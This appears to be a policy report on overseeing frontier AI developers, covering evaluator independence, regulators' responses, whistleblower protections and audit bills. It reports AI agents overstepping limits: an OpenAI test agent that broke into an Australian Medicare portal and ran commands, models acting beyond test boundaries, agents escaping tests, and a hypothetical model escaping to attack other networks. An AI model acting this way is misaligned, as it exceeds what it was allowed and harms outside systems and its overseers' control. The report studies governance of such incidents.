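Anthropic pays Accenture and also does business with it. Tom's Guide reported that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture would therefore have more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than METR, which would lose access but no revenue.

People also move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage. Experience inside a company helps evaluators know which questions to ask, but it can also leave them with friends there or a grudge against the company. Two of the Carnegie report's contributors moved in the other direction, to developers. The prospect of such a move gives evaluators a reason to be polite to developers even before they receive a job offer.

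An evaluator's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its staff's careers. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey the report relied on gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator. METR published two more reviews of Anthropic's reports that autumn.

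So evaluators don't always lose access when they publicly criticise a developer. But this criticism was about the quality of an argument. The relationship might be less likely to survive a finding that Anthropic had broken a commitment or that a model was too dangerous to release. METR's review also did not cover whether Anthropic was right to give only summaries of the internal tests and surveys that its report relied on heavily.

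Evaluators can also refuse to give a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its work with developers, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A company can more easily use an evaluator as advertising if that evaluator always gives a verdict, however little it has seen.

### Developers' reasons for limits

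The developers' main worry is that evaluators will leak trade secrets. METR works with several competing developers at once, and a researcher who learns how one company trains its models will still know it when visiting the next. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

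Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that no sensitive information was reached in either case. The incidents show that attackers consider METR worth targeting, though they don't show that it is careless, and developers have had much worse incidents. An evaluator that held secrets from four frontier developers would be an even more attractive target.

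Testing can cause harm. OpenAI (2026) said in August that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Evaluators often need models with reduced safeguards, so a developer has good reason to ask how evaluators will contain those models.

These reasons justify some limits much better than others. Requiring evaluators to use company laptops that never leave the building protects secrets without affecting what they conclude. A ban on working for two developers at once would also protect secrets, but METR's pilot needed evidence from four companies, and few qualified evaluators could replace METR. Having another employee present during interviews does little for secrecy, since the interviewee already works for the company, and mainly lets managers find out who said what.

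The need to protect secrets is also a weak reason to give a company the right to approve whole reports. The company can remove any secrets from a draft and let the rest appear. If the draft reveals a security flaw that the company hasn't fixed, a short delay in publication would be enough.

Decisions about publication are difficult when the finding itself is a secret. Suppose METR discovered that a new model is much harder to monitor because of an unpublished design that also makes it much more capable. Competitors would learn something valuable from even a vague version of this finding, but the public would have a strong interest in knowing it. At Anthropic, METR might not see the design. If it did, and Anthropic redacted the finding, METR could say the redaction was unjustified, but readers would have to decide whom to believe without knowing what was missing.

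## What happens when developers withhold information from regulators or oppose them?

Outside evaluators work at a developer by invitation, and can do little if it stops inviting them. A government that is refused information can change the law, so withholding information from a government is riskier for a developer than withholding it from evaluators. But a new law can take years, and it usually applies to the developer's more cooperative competitors too.

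### Why regulators start with persuasion

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should start with persuasion and escalate only when a company fails to cooperate. They picture the regulator's options as a pyramid. Advice and persuasion form the wide base, where most cases end. The next levels are warnings, fines and criminal prosecution, and the top is the loss of the company's licence. The regulator should move back down once the company starts to cooperate.

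Companies have a reason to hide their mistakes from a regulator that punishes every honest one, and they can easily exploit a regulator that only ever persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite think persuasion works best when everyone knows severe penalties are available. They also worry that years of friendly dealings could lead to regulatory capture, so they proposed letting public interest groups see what the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies, and challenge it if it becomes too lenient.

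Studies of real regulators give the theory mixed support. In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), Makkai and Braithwaite tested Braithwaite's own ideas by following Australian nursing homes after inspections. Compliance improved at homes whose inspectors clearly disapproved of violations but treated managers with respect. It got worse where inspectors humiliated managers. Inspectors who tolerated violations also had poorer results than those who were firm but respectful.

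Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement*, found less support for the theory that regulators should become tougher with businesses that resist and gentler with those that cooperate. In a survey of large Australian businesses, they found little evidence that the country's competition regulator did this, and only limited evidence that doing so improved compliance. The theory may be hard to follow in practice because officials have to work out whether a company is resisting or just confused.

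Most authorities that deal with frontier developers can ask for information or access but cannot penalize a developer that refuses.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

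After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to make the Medicare portal's server run commands sent through the public interface without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

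After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched its records of earlier agent activity and found the breach. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but told nobody in the Australian government until 10 September. Even then, it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and took the portal offline four days later.

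The flaw thus stayed open for about 88 days after the agent used it:

| Period | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 54 days | OpenAI, by monitoring its agents, or Services Australia, by detecting the intrusion |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email to the portal's closure | Between 5 and 6 days | Services Australia |

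OpenAI's decision to wait accounts for about a third of that time. The direct harm seems to have been small, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor. But for those 29 days, OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government server and the people who could fix it did not. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

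The delay also damaged trust in OpenAI. Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the wait and the use of a public mailbox, according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company's response "was not good enough". Altman had declined to appear, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

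Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This is plausible, since security researchers normally report flaws to this sort of inbox. But those researchers have usually only found the flaw, whereas OpenAI's own agent had exploited this one.

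The government was also slow. Its AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. By then, a minister's staff were worried that OpenAI would go public first, and the security chief at Services Australia had said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to disclose anything about the breach unless both sides consented. Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, so the government was partly responsible for the public not knowing about it during the previous two weeks.

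Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. So Australia depended on OpenAI to disclose the breach, however late it did so. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, noted that in some other cases OpenAI had chosen not to disclose its agents' malicious activity at all. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site, but the inquiry had no independent way to check this.

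### What Australia did next

Parliament had set up its AI inquiry in August, before anyone in the government knew about the breach. On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

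On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies. It announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government didn't publish the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The federal police said they had not opened a criminal investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime.

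The announcement sounded firmer than the recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, which is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The government plans to introduce its AI standards to parliament in 2027.

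According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), one of the 46 recommendations in the inquiry's final report is that regulators should not be able to penalise a company on the basis of information it had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties for what they found. This follows the logic of responsive regulation. OpenAI would have had another reason not to send its email if it had expected the email to become evidence against it. The drawback is that a company could report an incident mainly to make punishment harder, because investigators would then have to prove the same facts some other way.

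OpenAI's conduct has already changed somewhat. The company says it told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, which Kwon attributed to new real-time monitoring. He also said OpenAI had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information, and that it would support mandatory reporting.

### Early access for government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026, Anthropic left AISI out of testing for Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that it gave only to approved partners. This had never happened with an Anthropic model before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had recently published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, so it had good reason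 to want to test the next version.

The decision may not have been Anthropic's. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the US had finished its own tests of Astra by then, or it didn't apply the policy consistently.

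A developer would find it hard to refuse such a request, because the government had already shown that it could impose restrictions. In June it had temporarily stopped Anthropic from offering its latest models to foreign users.

The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

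Neither the American institute, CAISI, nor its British counterpart, AISI, can compel a developer to cooperate. But CAISI belongs to the government that regulates developers' exports, which gives them a reason to cooperate. AISI can offer them little beyond technical expertise and a respected opinion. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when a developer and the public institute disagree about a model's safety.

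### Meta and the European code of practice

Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary and describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act requires. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

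Meta's refusal to sign the code was lawful but didn't exempt it from the Act. By not signing, Meta gave up an agreed way to show that it complies. It also risked a mild form of escalation, because the European Commission had warned that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information.

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, and it issued information requests that month. A request doesn't imply wrongdoing, and the Commission can send one to companies whether or not they signed the code. It can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. METR couldn't threaten a comparable penalty when it questioned OpenAI in June 2026.

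### Lobbying, subpoenas and obstruction

A developer obstructs oversight when it stops an authority from finding out whether it follows the rules, for example by destroying records, lying to investigators or defying a lawful order. Lobbying, which tries to change the rules, is legal and can be useful because legislators often know less about the technology than the companies do. It can still weaken oversight if it removes powers an overseer would have used.

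Some opposition has targeted individual legislators. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It says it wants one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. The first candidate it chose to oppose was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

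Opposing a candidate is ordinary politics, but a state legislator who sees a colleague face a campaign of this size may hesitate to sponsor a similar bill. This would resemble the chilling effect of a dismissal and be just as hard to measure, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write. Companies that favour regulation also spend money on elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

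OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit groups in 2025 are harder to classify. Elon Musk was suing the company over its restructuring, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to demand documents from several of its critics. One was Encode, which had campaigned for California's SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI asked for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

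Kwon, who later apologised in Sydney, said that Encode had supported Musk's side in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and it was reasonable for a defendant to ask about those links. But that concern explains a request for funding records better than a request for messages about a state bill. The Midas Project, a small watchdog that said it had no funding from Musk, also got a subpoena.

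Subpoenas are lawful, and recipients can ask a court to narrow them, so using one isn't obstruction. But answering one costs money that a small nonprofit may not have, and people may stop confiding in a group if OpenAI could later read their messages. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted groups like these to watch for signs that a regulator had become too close to a company. Some people inside OpenAI also thought the company had gone too far, including Joshua Achiam, who publicly criticized the subpoenas.

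The Medicare delay fits neither category, because OpenAI wasn't trying to change a rule and no Australian law appears to have required it to report the breach sooner. A government has to create a duty to report before stricter enforcement can address this kind of withholding.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026, the government was a customer rather than an overseer. Anthropic's terms barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

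The department argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that the law already limited surveillance. Anthropic said that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't kept up with AI. It sued, claiming the government was punishing it for its views. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

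Both sides had reasonable arguments, and which one a reader favors may depend on whether they trust the company or the government more with this decision. The effect on oversight depends mainly on what other developers learned from the dispute. If they concluded that a company can lose its federal business by openly disagreeing with the government, they might tell officials less about their models' limits. Or they might have concluded only that they shouldn't put restrictions in military contracts.

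The dispute doesn't seem to have ended Anthropic's cooperation with the rest of the government. According to Mint, the company appeared to have followed the White House's request about AISI that September. That cooperation reduced what another government could see.

### Did conflict lead to tougher oversight?

Several official inquiries and proposals followed these disputes. Some cite the conduct that prompted them, while others had started earlier or also have other causes.

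| Response | Documented link to developers' conduct | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's planned reporting rules | The government ordered its review because of the Medicare breach | It had already committed to national AI standards in July |
| House of Commons report | It cites agents that escaped tests and accessed government systems | It also responds to wider risks, such as freely downloadable models |
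| Senate investigation of OpenAI | Its subject is the Hugging Face attack | It concerns the attack as well as any withholding of information |
| FTC inquiry into AI developers | No public link to a particular dispute | It reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack |
| Investigations promised for the new Congress | Planned topics include how AI companies disclose safety incidents | Voters had many reasons for changing the majority |

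The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure didn't cause the inquiry, although later events could have widened it.

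Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened the Senate investigation in September, so interest in holding developers to account isn't limited to one party. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice. People can dislike data centres because of electricity prices, so the poll is weak evidence of what voters thought about withheld safety information.

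Australia provides the clearest evidence that withholding information can lead to tougher oversight. Its government complained specifically about OpenAI's late notice and then proposed penalties for late reporting. But the agent's break-in and OpenAI's silence became public at the same time, so it's hard to know how Australia would have reacted to a prompt report. OpenAI reported the later New South Wales breach within 48 hours, but this allows only a rough comparison because ministers were already angry and the two breaches may have differed in seriousness.

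There is less evidence that open conflict has weakened oversight. AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 is the best-documented setback for a public overseer in 2026, and it seems to have resulted from a US government request rather than a quarrel between AISI and Anthropic. Other damage would be hard to see. If a developer reacts to criticism by sharing fewer doubts with officials, neither side may announce it.

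As of early December, most of the tougher oversight was also still only proposed. Australia had no new reporting duty, and the House of Commons committee can recommend laws but can't pass them alone. The new Congress could act sooner, because its committees can investigate without waiting for a new law. Twenty House Democrats have asked OpenAI about its dismissed researchers, and from January Democrats will chair the committees that could subpoena the company for answers.

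## What do whistleblower and audit laws protect?

Whistleblower laws protect employees who volunteer information, while audit laws give an outsider the right to ask for it. California has had a whistleblower law for frontier developers since January 2026, but it protects only certain employees who report certain dangers to certain recipients. No American law in force in early December 2026 required a frontier developer to undergo an audit. Illinois will be the first state to require one, in 2028.

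### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may not include an engineer who maintains the servers or a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon. California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees when they report violations of the law, but not when they report dangers that are legal.

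One of the two things a covered employee can report is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

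SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of its transparency rules. This protection may be more useful, because large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who learns that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can report that without having to show that lives were at risk. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. But if a developer promises less in its framework, its employees have fewer violations to report.

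In both cases the employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information, but doesn't have to be right. The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, nonprofits, or California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report their safety incidents to that office. The older law probably fills part of this gap, since it covers reports of violations to government agencies.

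Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response to the person who made the report. Officers and directors must see the disclosures and responses at least once a quarter, except for anyone the employee accuses. This means the board would see at least the concerns raised through this channel, when it might otherwise mistake silence for agreement. The law doesn't say how quickly the company must fix anything.

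An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. This helps employees when the developer gives another reason for a dismissal, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its motives.

A judge can also grant a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. But the law's fines of up to $1 million cover failures to publish, report or follow a framework but not retaliation, so enforcement against retaliation depends heavily on employees being willing to sue.

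### The late amendments to SB 53

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late changes that narrowed California's AI law. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version covered contractors as well as employees and would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The final law does neither. According to another California Legislature analysis, amendments removed contractors and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

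Excluding contractors from whistleblower protection matters because developers often use outside specialists to test models. These specialists may see the same faults as employees, and a company can usually end a contract more easily than it can dismiss an employee.

The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, didn't explain the individual changes. His communications director said they came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details. When the outlet asked who had taken part, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions."

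Wiener's office defended the law as a whole in its press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, which said that SB 53 protected whistleblowers at leading AI labs and carried out the recommendations of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom. That is a reasonable defence of passing the bill, but it doesn't explain why contractors had to lose their protection.

Politics probably explains some of the narrowing. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI safety bill in 2024, and opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions, so a broader bill might have failed too. No public record shows who asked for which change. Luskin (2025), who criticized the final text in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credited it with protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees about their rights.

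### Protection in Europe and in Congress

The European Union's AI Act relies on a 2019 directive that protects whistleblowers in many industries. Since August 2026, the directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and they can report to a public authority without telling the company first. If the company later penalizes them, it has to prove that it had another reason.

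The directive also protects people who go public, but usually only if they first reported the breach to an authority that failed to take appropriate action in time. They can skip this step if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, that an authority would probably do nothing, or that reporting to one would expose them to retaliation.

The directive also counts conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it, and the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. So a dangerous practice that is legal in California is more likely to count as a breach in Europe. But the protection works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably do little for an employee dismissed by an American company in San Francisco.

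In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a danger. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal because it covers any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the employee can't point to a broken law or predict 50 casualties.

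The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration. It offers whistleblowers no reward, unlike the laws that pay people who expose fraud against the government. Rewards would be harder to design here because a warning that prevents an accident doesn't recover any money to share.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the separate bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. The attempt seems to have failed, since The Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

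### Three employees

Suppose a frontier developer lets a new model work unmonitored on its internal network at weekends. No law specifically forbids this, and the company's safety framework doesn't cover it. Three employees think the model could escape and attack other companies' computers. Ana tells her manager, Ben tells a regulator, and Carla tells a nonprofit evaluator.

| Law | Ana, who tells her manager | Ben, who tells a regulator | Carla, who tells a nonprofit evaluator |
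|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for safety staff | Protected if the danger is catastrophic | Protected if the danger is catastrophic and he tells the attorney general or a federal authority | Not protected |
| California's older law, for other staff | Not protected, because the practice is legal | Not protected, for the same reason | Not protected |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected on the same condition, usually after trying to tell the employer | Not protected |
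| EU directive | Protected if the practice breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose | Protected on the same condition | Probably not protected for a private conversation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Would be protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Would be protected on the same condition | Probably would not be protected |

Ana's protection in California depends on her job and how bad she expects the attack to be. SB 53 covers her if she works on safety and reasonably fears $1 billion in damage, but not if she fears an attack that would shut down one hospital and endanger 20 patients. New York's general law, which Sayidali and colleagues call an exception among state laws, would protect her in both cases.

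Ben faces the same test in California, but his protection also depends on which office he warns. If he warns the Office of Emergency Services, SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't cover him, and the older law doesn't protect him because he isn't reporting a violation.

Carla has the least protection, even if she is right and the danger is enormous. Whistleblower laws usually list people who can order the company to act or who have a public duty to investigate. A nonprofit evaluator has neither that power nor that duty, although it may be better than a regulator at judging whether the model could escape. SB 53 also stops developers from using contracts to prevent disclosures to the people on its list, but it doesn't stop them from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who talks to an evaluator.

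Carla could send the same warning to the attorney general. SB 53 might protect that report, but not her conversation with the evaluator, and the company could say it dismissed her for the conversation. The attorney general couldn't easily share her report with the evaluator. SB 53 expressly lets the office pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention nonprofits.

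The company's permission would help Carla, but it isn't the same as legal protection. Her manager might approve a conversation and later claim she went beyond what they agreed, which resembles part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

Lawmakers have a reason to leave this gap, because anyone can start a nonprofit and protecting disclosures to all of them could let whistleblowers share a company's secrets with almost anyone. Lawmakers could limit that risk by protecting only disclosures to evaluators that the government has registered or licensed. Two federal proposals would create such evaluators.

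### Illinois's audits and the voluntary accord

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Whistleblower protection starts on 1 January 2027 and audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Employees will get internal reporting channels, and an amendment to the state's general whistleblower law will ban retaliation for good-faith reports of violations (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

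Illinois SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the disclosure-based laws in California and New York. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how involved those assessors were with a new model, but neither it nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit.

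Illinois lets AI developers choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. Unlike in Gujarat, the auditor's report will reach the public, and the auditor may have a reputation to protect. But Gujarat's rules on auditors' qualifications didn't make its audits reliable. Compliance audits are also limited to checking whether the developer followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

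California has considered other ways to use outside reviewers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits, encouraging them to seek it but also to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by auditors, but it wouldn't have required any developer to hire one. Neither bill was in force in early December 2026.

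Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It isn't legally enforceable, and a company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment.

| Measure | Who chooses and pays the reviewer | Conflicts of interest | Access | When it starts |
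|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer hires the auditor | The auditor must be independent | The law sets access requirements | January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer chooses and may pay, but pay can't depend on the result | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | One year after the bill becomes law |
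| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer hires from a pool licensed by the government | The verifier must show independence from the AI industry | Unredacted records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | One year after the government licenses a verifier with capacity |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has start dates that apply to companies already large enough to be covered. A developer that reaches the required size later would have 90 days to comply.

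### Two federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It included whistleblower protections and would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. None of its nine sections, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), is about whistleblowers.

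The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides much more for outside review. It would require a yearly compliance audit for any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would have to assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework had enough power to carry it out. Research on bank risk officers suggests that this assessment is useful.

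Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge both whether the developer had followed its framework and whether its safeguards were adequate. It would report at least every six months, and sooner if new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

Several provisions address the problems that evaluators have had under voluntary arrangements:

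- The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for a softer version first.
- The report would have to describe any material limits on the verifier's access.
- Officials could read the unredacted report and have the Commerce Department review a redaction they thought too broad.
- Officials could order another assessment to reproduce or validate a finding, a little like the back-checks in Gujarat.

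The verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give it a reason to report problems, even though the developer hires it. It might also lead verifiers to recommend every conceivable fix to protect themselves. The bill would also shield licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which might persuade more organisations to do the work but would remove one reason to be careful.

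Under the bill, a developer couldn't lawfully refuse a licensed verifier timely access to staff the verifier reasonably needed to interview. But the bill wouldn't protect those staff from dismissal or other retaliation afterwards.

Anthropic's draft bill includes whistleblower protection, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review large developers and their models and have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act sets the same deadline for verifiers.

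The two proposals differ more on who can order restrictions on a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order restricting it. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The court requirement would give developers more protection against a mistaken or political order, but it could delay action in an emergency. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in how they work. Its bill is an early, private draft and could change.

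### What would happen to state laws

Both proposals would override some state laws on disclosure, outside review and incident reporting. Trahan's July summary said the FRONTIER Act's override was aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors argue that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. A single standard would be simpler for companies to follow, and federal auditors might reach developers that a state struggles to regulate.

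If the override took effect as soon as the bill became law, Illinois's audits could end before the federal ones began. State protection for whistleblowers might also weaken. The FRONTIER Act's override doesn't list whistleblowing, so SB 53's ban on retaliation could survive. But SB 53 lets employees report only two things: catastrophic risks and violations of its transparency rules. If Congress overrode those rules, employees might be able to report only catastrophic risks, unless California amended the law to cover reports of federal violations.

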